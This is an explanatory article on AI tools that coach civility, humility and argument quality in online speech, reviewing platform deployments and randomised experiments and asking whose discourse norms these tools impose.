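# AI Tools That Coach Civility and Argument, and Whose Norms They Teach

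## What AI tools that coach speech do

An AI coaching tool reads a person's message, usually before anyone else sees it, and gives feedback meant to change how that person communicates. Some tools score the message for rudeness. Others show a reminder before it is sent, suggest gentler wording, discuss the message with the writer, or mark its argument roughly as a teacher would mark an essay. Neighbourhood networks, game companies, academic conferences and apps for separated parents have all used such tools, and anyone with a chatbot can get similar help by asking it for a calmer version of an email.

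Every coaching tool applies some discourse norm, a shared expectation about how people should speak to and argue with one another. A spelling checker can rely on a dictionary, but no reference book settles whether a furious resident may call a councillor an idiot, so someone at the company or research team behind the tool usually decides. Researchers have asked whether the tools change behaviour, whether they make people write alike, whose values they reflect, and who has the right to set the standard.

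Most of these tools use classifiers or language models. A classifier sorts its input into categories. Developers give it many examples that people have labelled, say "rude" or "not rude", and adjust it until its output matches the labels. Given a new comment, it then returns the probability that the comment is rude. Developers train a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. A language model can also score comments, as well as write new ones.

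### One angry comment, five operations

In an invented example, a town council stops opening its library on Saturdays, and a resident comments under the announcement: "You idiots shut the library on the one day working people can use it. None of you has ever had a real job."

The simplest thing a tool can do with the comment is score it. A classifier might give it a toxicity score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, an estimate of how likely readers are to find the comment rude enough to make people leave the discussion. The score contains no information about library hours, and the resident may never see it, since a website can use it only to decide which comments a moderator checks. A tool can also score the whole thread. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension that estimates the risk that a conversation on the Reddit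 debate forum ChangeMyView will turn uncivil and shows people that estimate while they draft a reply. Such a tool could warn the resident because of what other people had already written.

When a user presses "post", a pre-posting prompt points to the site's rules and offers a chance to edit. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor has used one, the Kindness Reminder, for years. Nextdoor's *Cultivating a kinder world* describes another feature, which gives users tips on tone before they start writing in a thread that shows signs of getting heated.

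In a rewrite suggestion, a language model supplies the new wording. It might change the library comment to "I'm disappointed that the library will close on Saturdays, as this is the only day many working people can visit." This removes the insult and the charge that the councillors know nothing of working life. That charge was rude and unproven, but it may well have been what the resident most wanted to say. Makers of these tools tend to promise that rewrites preserve the meaning, but removing anger changes the meaning if the anger was part of it.

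Some tools coach through conversation, which takes longer. A chatbot might ask the resident what the council should do now, or whether a councillor would read past the first two words. *This ChatGPT prompt stopped me from sending an angry message* (Caswell, 2026) is a first-person account of a homemade version, a standing instruction to ChatGPT meant to slow down an emotional reaction during an argument. Sway, a chat platform for students who disagree, adds an AI guide to a conversation between two people.

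Grading concerns the argument rather than the tone. A grader would identify a claim (the library should open on Saturdays) and a reason (working people cannot come on other days), note that nothing supports the reason, and mark down the last sentence as an irrelevant attack on the councillors. The score might be two out of five. Researchers have tried language models in this role. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) compares several models' scores for debate transcripts with the judgements of human annotators, who considered, among other things, how strong the arguments were and whether they had premises.

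### Where people meet these tools

Social platforms have the largest deployments. Nextdoor had more than 105 million verified members when it published its latest transparency report in March 2026, and Nextdoor (2026) lists AI-powered Kindness Reminders among the measures in use during 2025. The fullest figures are older and come from Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2024). In 2023, 36% of the people who saw a reminder edited or withheld their comment, and 26% of those who saw an AI rewrite published it. These are the company's own numbers, and they do not show how many people would have edited or withheld their comment without a reminder. The share who did so after seeing one was already 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2022, before Nextdoor introduced the language model, so the AI rewrites did not visibly raise that share.

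Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, has shown real-time warnings to players who break its language rules since May 2025. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports experiments in which warnings and time-outs together cut filtered chat messages by 5% and penalties arising from abuse reports by 6%. Because time-outs are punishments, these reductions cannot be attributed to the warnings alone. In March 2026 Roblox also began replacing profanity automatically. LinkedIn, by contrast, replaced its AI tool for enhancing posts with a proofreader in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026).

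Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a well-known tool for scoring news comments. The New York Times adopted it in 2017, according to OODA Loop, and it will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. General writing aids are available for classrooms and offices. Grammarly's home page, *Free AI Writing Assistance*, lists an "AI Grader" and a "Reader Reactions" agent, and markets the company's products to students, sales teams and personnel departments.

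Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, is a less obvious setting for these tools but by far the best documented. For its 2025 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, let a team add a "Review Feedback Agent" to its reviewing website. The agent sent reviewers advice on comments that were vague, mistaken about the paper or unprofessional. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with the agent. Chance decided whether none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback, so the groups started out alike on average and researchers could attribute later differences to the feedback. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, against 9.4% in the control group.

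The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the higher one leaves out 3,521 reviews that were randomly selected but got no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to correct. Counting all of those as unchanged lowers the figure to about 22%, still more than double the control group's. ICLR has since grown warier of reviewers using language models themselves. Its guidance for reviewers at the 2027 meeting suggests that they skip the model and submit their original text, because organisers and authors are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

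Separated parents can buy apps that check the tone of their messages to each other about their children. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* describes a tool that flags language that could raise tension and proposes a calmer version in a tone the parent picks: considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional. A competitor, TalkingParents, sells a "Sentiment Scanner" with a similar rewriting aid, in an app that keeps every message in a court-admissible record.

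People also use chatbots that weren't built to coach speech. Freese (2026), in *The reasonable person machine*, calls requests such as "soften the tone" one of the most common uses of generative AI. That may be right, but the essay gives no figures.

### Five qualities that are easy to confuse

These tools are designed for different goals, though their product pages use "kind", "civil", "respectful" and "constructive" almost interchangeably. A sentence that meets one goal can fall short of another.

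Politeness is a matter of form, such as greetings, softeners, titles and the absence of swearing. Civility means treating others in a discussion with respect, and people dispute what that requires. "With the greatest respect, madam, people from your estate are not equipped to judge a library budget" is polite, but most readers would not find it civil. Absence of toxicity is a third standard, based on a prediction about how readers will react. "Bloody hell, Priya, you're right, I was reading the wrong table" is a generous concession between people who know each other, but a classifier that has learned to associate swearing with rudeness could give it a high toxicity score. The same classifier could let the remark about the estate through.

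Intellectual humility is recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and beliefs. Quality of reasoning is how well the reasons given support the claim. "I may be wrong, but my horoscope was against Saturday opening" sounds humble, but the reason it gives doesn't support the claim. "Closing on Saturdays will never save money, because the staff are on fixed salaries and the heating runs all weekend" is a decent argument if the facts are right, but a humility checker would flag the word "never".

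An example like that last case appears in the instructions Thakkar and colleagues published for their agent, which pair sample comments with the feedback each should receive. One sample reviewer writes that a method for estimating a quantity "will NEVER work well in high dimensions due to variance", and cites four papers that took another route for that reason. The recommended feedback is about wording, and advises the reviewer to avoid absolute statements and present the point as a concern about scalability. The developers filed this example under personal attacks and inappropriate remarks, although the comment attacks nobody.

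### Where the norm gets in

It takes six decisions to turn someone's idea of good conversation into the box on the resident's screen, and each one can introduce a norm.

A tool that coaches speech starts with a definition of the speech it targets. Nextdoor's category of "hurtful" content covers whatever neighbours consider uncivil, such as insults, rudeness and name-calling, so "idiots" would qualify. The ICLR instructions target remarks about an author's personality, knowledge or experience, so "None of you has ever had a real job" would also qualify, even without the insult. An earlier product page, OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter™ for Messaging*, advertised a tool that would flag language that could come off as "upsetting, humiliating, or even aggressive". But a message such as "I am applying for full custody" will upset the parent who reads it, however it is worded.

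The people who label examples also influence what a tool treats as uncivil. KTNV's *Nextdoor rolls out 'Kindness Reminder' feature* explained that the reminder appeared if a reply resembled a previously flagged one. The labellers were therefore neighbours who complained. If they flagged swearing but not condescension, a tool that learned from their reports would do the same.

Training can spread a norm further than anyone intended. Roblox says it derived its specialised filter models from a larger model, using a mix of real and simulated messages. A small model made this way can inherit the larger model's standard for what breaks the rules, including its mistakes. Before launching its AI rewrites, Nextdoor worked with outside partners to tune the model to fit local ways of speaking, which suggests that the company expected the default voice to sound wrong in some places. Only 0.16% of the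 people who saw the AI reminder sent in criticism, such as that the rewrite changed their meaning or did not sound like them. But few people fill in feedback forms, so this is weak evidence that the rest were content.

A language model also needs an instruction, and people can at least read the norm it contains. The ICLR agent used a checklist to look for requests for something already in the paper, for vague or unjustified claims, for complaints about novelty without a comparison to earlier work, and for personal attacks. The instructions also told the model not to mention the checklist, so reviewers received the advice without the rule behind it, though anyone can now look up the rule in the published paper. More forums may soon have to write such instructions. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, administrators who are losing their toxicity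 classifier are advised to use a general language model. A forum owner can read and amend a paragraph of instructions far more easily than a few million labels. But the model's training fills in whatever the paragraph leaves vague. Someone who types only "make me sound reasonable" leaves nearly everything to the training, and Freese complains that the result often resembles "the language institutions already prefer".

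The threshold determines when the tool steps in. The library comment, which scored 0.86, triggers a prompt at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold lets fewer real insults through but interrupts more friends who are joking. Roblox sends messages its small models are unsure about to much larger ones that can weigh more context. The ICLR team set its threshold partly through written instructions, telling the model that most comments were already good enough and that it should not nitpick. It then had another model remove advice that was too trivial to send.

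Whether "coaching" is the right word for these tools depends mostly on what happens when the user declines the advice. On Nextdoor, residents can post the comment unchanged, and in 2023 nearly two-thirds of those who saw a reminder did so. OurFamilyWizard lets parents edit or ignore a suggestion and doesn't show the flags to anyone else. ICLR reviewers could also ignore their feedback, which played no part in decisions on papers, but the conference's programme chairs could see it. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed some of these reviewers and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted advice that seemed to challenge their judgement of the paper.

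If a Roblox player types "Hurry tf up!", others may see "Hurry up!", along with a notice that the system has rephrased the text. The original still counts as a violation, and a player who keeps swearing faces the usual penalties. Roblox describes the feature as a steering wheel rather than a stop sign, but players cannot decline the rephrasing. Even where writers can decline an AI tool's suggestions, the suggestions may still influence their views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* covers research in which a model's writing suggestions nudged people's opinions even when they ignored the suggested words.

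## Experiments on platforms built by researchers

Researchers who build their own chat rooms can randomly assign who gets the tool and question everyone afterwards. This lets them find out what people would have written without a prompt, which usage figures like Nextdoor's don't show. But their participants are strangers paid to talk for a few minutes, usually about a subject the researchers picked.

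### Rewrites in arguments about gun laws

Much of the later work builds on an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 people for online chats about gun regulation in the United States in October 2022. Each pair had one person who wanted stricter gun laws and one who thought the laws were about right or too strict. The researchers randomly assigned some pairs an AI assistant, which only one of the two people could use.

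The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message in every other turn. GPT-3 offered three alternatives in random order. One restated the partner's point to show that the user had understood it. Another affirmed the partner's right to a different view, with phrases such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue". A third made the message more polite. The user could send any of these, edit them or send the original. The assistant stepped in whether the message was courteous or insulting, so the experiment tests rewriting alone, without the classifier and threshold that determine when a commercial tool appears.

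Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The polite version made up 40% of the accepted ones, and the other two versions made up 30% each. The paper reports 2,742 suggestions and 1,798 acceptances, and The Decoder's *chatbots can improve online political debate* repeated these totals, but they may count everything twice, which would not change the two-thirds share. The paper's text analysis covers 899 original messages that users replaced with a rewrite, exactly half of 1,798. Also, only about 520 people had the assistant, and their chats were supposed to end after four prompts, which allows for roughly 2,100 prompts at most.

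The accepted rewrites contained more hedges, positive emotion and signs of agreement than the original messages, and covered the same mix of topics. However, keeping the same topic doesn't show that a rewrite kept the same meaning. For example, "Ban the lot" and "I'd be glad to see somewhat tighter rules" both fall under the topic of stricter gun laws.

After the chat, Argyle and colleagues used five survey questions to measure conversation quality, meaning whether people felt heard, understood and respected. They used four more to measure democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant political opponents the same right to hold and argue their views that one wants for oneself. For one of these four, people rated how much they agreed with the statement "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation".

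The partners, who received the rewritten messages, gained most. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, they rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in the control chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In full-length chats, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The users did not rate the conversation any better, which is unsurprising because the rewrites aimed to make the other person feel understood. Yet the users' reciprocity rose nearly as much as their partners'. Choosing a kinder message may have changed the sender, or kinder messages may only have brought kinder replies, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

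Neither person's views on gun policy changed more than they did in the control chats. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that a language model can improve a conversation without pushing anyone towards a position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that any of the effects had lasted.

### Why early departures complicate the estimate

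Only 698 of the 1,574 participants, or 44%, were in chats that ran to the intended length. The rest were in chats that one person left early, although nearly all of these participants still filled in the final survey. About 200 participants were in chats that ended before the assistant could appear.

This leaves two ways to calculate the effect. Comparing everyone in the assisted chats with everyone in the control chats preserves the random assignment, but it includes people whom the assistant never reached, which dilutes the result. Comparing only chats of equal length removes the dilution, but people decide how long to stay. If hostile pairs usually break up early and the assistant keeps some of them talking, the full-length assisted chats would contain more hostile people than the full-length control chats, and the comparison would understate the benefit. If hostile people instead quit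 because the pop-ups annoyed them, the comparison would overstate it.

Argyle and colleagues report both kinds of comparison. The second gives a causal effect only if the assistant did not influence who stayed, an assumption that several of their tests support. About 44% of each group reached full length, which is also consistent with the assumption. But the people who stayed could still differ between the groups, because the assistant could have kept some hostile pairs and driven away as many impatient ones.

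The same problem affects the claim that more exposure produces larger effects. The researchers did not assign some people to receive one suggestion and others four. Someone who stays to the end of a gun argument with a stranger may respond more to kind wording than someone who leaves after two messages. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) illustrates a related difficulty with a chatbot that opens two conversations identically. The conversations quickly diverge because the participants differ in who they are and how they deal with incivility. Since the length of a chat depends partly on the people in it, researchers can't treat it quite like a drug dose.

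### Feedback that asks for humility

In a more recent trial, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted people to show intellectual humility, which they can do even when angry. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, the researchers regard civility and the absence of toxicity as minimum requirements and note that civility can mean tempering justified anger.

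The participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, discussed abortion, climate change or immigration on an imitation of Reddit. The opening posts contradicted each participant's stated opinion, and AI characters replied to whatever the participant wrote. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to humble, neutral or arrogant characters, and separately to receive feedback or not. This produced six groups, so the researchers could check whether feedback still worked when the characters were arrogant.

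In the groups with feedback, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified each draft as humble, neutral or arrogant. Humble drafts were posted immediately. For the others, GPT-4.1 wrote advice on making the comment humbler, and the participant could post the original, the suggested version or something in between. The researchers scored each posted comment −1 if arrogant, 0 if neutral and 1 if humble, and averaged each person's scores.

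Feedback raised that average by about 0.25, which is equivalent to one comment in four moving up a category, from arrogant to neutral or from neutral to humble. D'Alonzo and colleagues describe this less clearly as a 25% increase. People wrote more arrogantly among arrogant AI characters and more humbly among humble ones, and feedback had a larger effect in both settings than among neutral characters. Feedback did not make people rate themselves as humbler, and there was no sign that it made them post less.

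The analysis covers 355 of the 513 people who enrolled. The others did not finish, failed attention checks or wrote too few comments. Many participants in the arrogant climate said they stopped because the conversation had become too toxic, and the analysis excludes any who did so before writing the minimum number of comments. The remaining groups with and without feedback were about the same size (175 and 180), but the people left in the arrogant climate may have been more tolerant of hostility than average.

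The tool held back neutral comments as well as arrogant ones, because the researchers wanted people to show humility, not just avoid arrogance. It flagged at least one comment from 170 of the 175 people in the feedback groups. To test their classifier, the researchers had earlier labelled 359 posts from political forums on Reddit, 229 of them as neutral and 55 as arrogant. The trial's rule, applied without error, would hold back 79% of those posts. One of the neutral examples is a plain statement that election workers left ballots unsupervised in a hotel lobby, which may be false but doesn't seem to lack humility.

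Writers can also meet this standard with little effort. The most common marker of humility in the labelled posts was first-person language that expresses an opinion without contempt. By that definition, the resident who wants the library open on Saturdays could go from neutral to humble by adding "I think". Some of the measured gain may come from changes like this, which are pleasant but give little evidence that anyone has recognised the limits of their knowledge.

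The scoring is a further problem. GPT-4.1 decided which drafts needed feedback, wrote the feedback and scored the comments that people finally posted. The main outcome did not use human readers. Following GPT-4.1's feedback would probably raise a comment's score from GPT-4.1, but a different scorer might find little difference.

D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too low, because the classifier mostly errs by labelling humble and arrogant posts neutral. That would be right if these errors were equally common with and without feedback. But the feedback steers people towards wording that GPT-4.1 classifies as humble, so the model may miss a smaller share of humble posts in the feedback groups than in the others, which would inflate the difference. Ratings by people who did not know which comments had received feedback would have provided a check independent of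 the model, although even trained annotators reached only moderate agreement on these labels.

### What tone does to the reply

The case for coaching depends partly on the idea that a better message gets a better answer. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested that idea without a coaching tool. About 3,300 people in the United States and Britain wrote down their position on a political issue that mattered to them, with their reasons. ChatGPT-4 then generated a counterargument to each response.

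The researchers randomly varied four features of the counterargument: whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful or disrespectful, whether it signalled a willingness to compromise, and whether its supposed author belonged to the participant's own party, belonged to the opposing party or mentioned no party. The participant then wrote a reply. The researchers called a reply high-quality if it was respectful, contained no partisan attack, and either tied a reason clearly to a position or showed willingness to compromise. This definition builds a discourse norm into the measurement, because a reply that attacks a party cannot count as high-quality, however good its evidence.

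A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by 9 percentage points, evidence by 6, openness to compromise by 5, and leaving out any mention of party by 4 or 5. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues estimate that these four features together would raise the share from 24% to 47%. A direct comparison of people who saw the best combination with people who saw the worst, roughly 150 in each group, gives a smaller and less certain difference, 47% against 29%.

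Tone had the largest single effect, but it accounted for less than half of the total. Evidence and openness to compromise helped about as much in rude messages as in polite ones. A tool that only softens wording therefore leaves out much of what seems to improve replies. However, disrespectful writers lost credibility as well as goodwill. Participants thought they made worse arguments and knew less about politics, whether their messages relied on evidence or on emotion.

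As in the gun experiment, a better exchange didn't change people's minds. None of the four features affected how strongly or confidently people held their positions, although evidence and respect made them more open to other views on the issue. The participants had chosen issues they cared about, which may explain some of that resistance. Each participant replied only once, so the experiment cannot show whether a polite start leads to a polite conversation over several messages.

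*Nudging Civility on Online Social Networks with Large Language Models* (t'Serstevens, Oschatz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI paraphrases can reduce incivility in simulated social media debates while preserving the disagreement. It studies outside observers as well as the people arguing. Most people who come across an argument online never join in, and coaching could affect them too. The abstract describes the design but gives no result.

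### Rooms that people can leave

A conversation may be polite only because everyone who disagreed has left. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied discussions that participants could leave. Their 711 participants met in 80 sessions and split into groups of three or four to discuss a controversial topic, such as whether to ban books about sexuality from public schools. The discussions ran for four rounds of three minutes each. After every round, people could stay, join another group or start a new one, and about a third moved.

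Some sessions had no AI help. In others, GPT-4o suggested messages based on the user's own opinion, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In a third set, the model also received the opinions of the other group members and was instructed to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and use a cooperative tone. The researchers then measured segregation, the extent to which people ended up in groups with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1.

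Segregation fell by 0.135 over the session when the suggestions took account of other people's views, a significant difference from the sessions without AI. Suggestions based only on the user's own opinion had no significant effect on this measure, and the average opinions of different groups drifted further apart. Hardly anyone changed their mind in any condition, so the change came from who chose to talk to whom. Huq and colleagues think the cooperative messages kept mixed groups pleasant enough to stay in. Without AI, people's messages became less positive the further their opinions were from the group's, but this decline nearly disappeared with cooperative suggestions.

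This is a good reason to look beyond single conversations, but the comparison between the two kinds of AI help is a little unfair. An ordinary writing assistant helps people say what they want to say, and is not usually instructed to be firm and avoid compromise. The result shows that the instruction matters a great deal, but it does not show what a tool with no instruction about other people's views would do.

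It is also unclear how much the participants learned. They sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used unedited, and AI text made up 37% of all messages in the cooperative condition, so GPT-4o wrote much of the friendlier conversation. The messages that people wrote themselves were also more positive than in sessions without AI, though by much less.

To test whether advice alone was enough, the researchers ran further sessions in which people saw an on-screen line advising them to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. Messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not change. Huq and colleagues conclude that people need suggested wording, not just a principle. This is plausible, but they ran the advice-only sessions in May 2026, about ten months after the main experiment. People were therefore not randomly assigned to get advice or suggestions, and the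 two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Adding arguments, and adding text

A tool can also try to improve a discussion without changing what anyone writes. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built ArgumentBot, which compares a conversation with a prepared list of arguments and introduces one that nobody has mentioned. It did this three times in each ten-minute discussion of whether health services should use AI. In one group, it asked whether people had considered that AI can spot rare symptoms.

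In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, most of them in groups of five, the bot led participants to mention more arguments. Not counting the bot's messages, control groups in the first experiment averaged 14.7 distinct arguments and groups with the bot averaged 16.2. In the second, control groups averaged 15.4, compared with 17.4 for groups where the bot appeared as a moderator and 16.6 where it appeared as an AI moderator. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference. When it posed as an ordinary participant, its effect on individuals was significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

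The extra arguments did not make people feel better represented. In the second experiment, participants rated the discussion as less representative in most of the groups with the bot. They also felt that people had a less equal chance to contribute, although the actual balance of comments was unchanged. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's remarks sometimes interrupted the conversation. The discussion lasted only ten minutes, and three of the messages came from the bot.

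ArgumentBot doesn't speak for participants, but it still involves a norm, because someone has to choose the arguments on its list. Vuk and colleagues drew the list from a survey of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. They acknowledge that it leaves out fringe opinions and that people who hold them may have felt less represented. The list also helped define success, since GPT-4o counted only arguments on the list, so a participant's point that none of the experts had thought of would have added nothing to the score.

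Other AI features have made discussions worse. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned groups of five, 680 people in all, to a control condition or one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ready-made replies, conversation starters, or feedback on drafts. The groups discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each.

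All four tools made comments longer and increased the number of dislikes. People rated the replies they received lower than the control group did in every condition except the one with ready-made replies. Where everyone had a tool, participants suspected 38% to 44% of the others of using AI, compared with 13.8% in the control groups. The participants with tools knew that the platform had an AI tool, which must explain some of the difference.

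These results do not contradict the gun experiment, because Møller and colleagues were not testing civility coaching. They instructed the model to make people more interested and active, and for the chat assistant and ready-made replies, they added that responses need not be especially respectful. Draft feedback came closest to coaching, since it could include advice on keeping a balanced tone. Dislikes still rose and ratings of replies fell with draft feedback, although people were also more likely to say that they shared values with others in their group (42.5%, up from 33.9%). They often ignored the advice when little was at stake. In the discussion of cats and dogs, they posted 41.7% of the comments that received feedback without changing them.

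A tool's effects may also depend on how many people in a conversation have it. Argyle and colleagues gave the assistant to one person in each pair, so every rewritten message went to someone writing without one. Møller and colleagues gave it to everyone in the group, which is closer to what happens when a platform launches a feature. People may welcome a validating phrase from one stranger but tire of it when four people in a row use it. No experiment described here varied the share of people with a tool while keeping the tool the same.

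### Paid strangers and short sessions

Random assignment makes these experiments good at detecting immediate effects, although the doubts about which participants stayed still apply. It is much harder to tell whether a neighbourhood forum would get the same benefit.

Payment is one reason to be cautious about these results. D'Alonzo and colleagues paid $2.50 for a task expected to take ten minutes, and Møller and colleagues paid $9.50 for 45 minutes. People who want to finish a task and collect their money have little reason to reject a pop-up's suggestions. Users in the gun experiment accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, whereas only 26% of the people who saw an AI rewrite on Nextdoor in 2023 published it. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nextdoor's tool responds to messages that look hurtful, and the people who write them may be particularly attached to their wording.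 But a civility tool most needs to persuade those people, and a sample of paid volunteers may include few of them. A field experiment on Reddit did recruit people who had recently posted toxic comments, and conversations with chatbots produced no significant change in their behaviour over the following month.

The participants also had no history with each other and would not deal with each other again. A resident who calls a councillor an idiot may have written polite letters for three years and will see the same councillor at the next meeting. That history can make anger more reasonable and unexpected courtesy look false. The trial of humility feedback was even further from ordinary life, because the participants knew they were talking to bots and could not hurt or win over anyone.

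A single session cannot show whether coaching teaches anything, because someone who has learned to argue more respectfully should still do so without the tool. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effects in a later survey, but the survey measured attitudes, not how people wrote. Neither D'Alonzo and colleagues nor Huq and colleagues collected another conversation with the tool switched off.

A single exposure might also understate the effect of regular use. Twelve messages with a stranger are a small part of anyone's experience of political argument, and Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that repeated exchanges could have stronger effects. Repetition could equally weaken the effect, as people learn to dismiss the prompt or recognise its stock phrases. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for weeks as they used a tool in conversations they would have had anyway.

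## Field experiments in working communities

Twitter, now called X, had already run an experiment of this kind in early 2021. For six weeks, 219,052 people used the site as they normally would, and a random half of them saw prompts before sending offensive replies. The participants were unpaid and chose whom they argued with. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, which also funded the research.

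### A second look before replying

The experiment covered only replies in English to other people. When someone pressed "Reply", a classifier estimated how likely the text was to contain threats, sexual harassment, personal attacks or similar content. If the estimate reached a threshold, a prompt showed the writer the text again and let them send, edit or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day. Before the launch, human judges reviewed a sample of replies that reached the threshold and, by majority vote, rated 95% of them toxic, so the prompt probably interrupted few harmless messages.

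People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Together, the revised and cancelled replies make up 31%, not far below Nextdoor's 36%, but many of the revisions changed very little. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and three more offensive. In 23 cases the writer had changed nothing of substance, and in another 18 had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. So only about one prompt in six led to a milder reply or none. Nextdoor's figure may include cosmetic edits too.

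During the experiment, people in the control group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies and people in the prompted group sent 5.8, which is 6.4% fewer. The overall reduction was small partly because most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. The control group sent about three offensive replies for every one that met all the conditions for a prompt, including the daily limit. The total number of replies did not fall significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have made people talk less.

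The prompts also affected what people wrote later. In the control group, 37.9% of people wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, compared with 36.3% in the prompted group. The gap widened with repetition, with 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group reaching five such replies. (This figure is 20% in the paper's discussion, which does not match its counts.) Katsaros and colleagues suggest that the prompts made people more careful about later posts. That may be right, but someone who cancels an insult has often left the argument, and so has fewer chances to write another. Others may have learned which words to disguise from the classifier, which both triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies.

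The prompts continued until the experiment ended, so it could not show whether any new habit would last without them. Their effect already seemed to be weakening, since people cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. More encouragingly, frequent offenders were receptive at first. People who went on to trigger five or more prompts responded to the first one much like people who triggered only one.

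### Chatbots for people whose comments moderators had removed

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) went beyond a pop-up and tried to get people to talk about why they had been rude. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, including forums about cute animals, social skills and India. They invited people after the community had removed one of their comments, if Perspective API had also given that comment a high toxicity score. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

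The researchers used five styles of chatbot, all based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the first wave, one chatbot explained why a person's removed comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm such comments do, and a third appealed to the community's norms and rules. All three began by quoting the comment and asking why the person had written it. Many people became defensive, so the researchers made the two chatbots in the second wave more casual and gave them broader opening questions. One asked what makes online conversations productive, and the other asked whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

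The median conversation had three messages from each side. Among people who answered the opening question, 21% showed some reflection on their own behaviour and 21% showed some hostility. One participant described being lonely, asking strangers for help and replying with "pent-up anger and sadness" when they were unkind. Another called the conversation cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity.

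In the second wave, 34% of conversations showed reflection, up from 12% in the first, and 11% showed hostility, down from 29%. Foote and colleagues conclude that a less confrontational approach works better. But they had also changed the invitation so that it no longer mentioned the removed comment, and 9% of people accepted it, down from 20%. People who agree to a general chat about how they use Reddit may be more willing to reflect before the chatbot has said anything.

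None of this showed up in what people posted over the following four weeks. Compared with the control groups, people assigned to chatbots showed no significant change in the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic, or the chance that moderators would remove another one. They also posted about as much as before. In the second wave, Reddit was no less likely to suspend their accounts.

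### Why behaviour may not have changed

One explanation that Foote and colleagues find especially compelling is that the people who had good conversations may have been those who rarely offended anyway. People who had posted more toxic comments in the previous month were indeed more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. This self-selection cannot have distorted the comparison with the control groups, because the people in those groups had accepted the same invitation, but it could have left the chatbots with little to improve.

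The experiment's own figures cast some doubt on that. Roughly 60% to 70% of people in the control groups had another comment removed within four weeks. Moderators remove comments for reasons other than rudeness, but a rate this high hardly fits a group of people who had slipped once. People who reflected on their behaviour improved no more than those who didn't, although this comparison was not randomised.

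The experiment may also have been too small. The control groups contained 91 people in the first wave and 249 in the second. For the chance of having another comment removed, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 8 in the first wave, and from a fall of 8 to a rise of 8 or 9 in the second. A 6% relative reduction in that chance, about the size of the effect on offensive replies at Twitter, would have been a fall of only about 4 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. The results do make a dramatic improvement unlikely, even though one had seemed possible from some of the conversations.

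Today's models are far more capable than the older ones used here. A newer chatbot could read the whole thread and might avoid some of the clumsiness that annoyed participants. Yet Foote and colleagues thought the older chatbots held these conversations well. They responded calmly to insults and gave suitable advice that the researchers had not scripted. A better model would help most if people were rude because nobody had properly explained the alternatives, but many participants already knew they were being toxic. Some said they enjoyed it, or that their targets deserved it.

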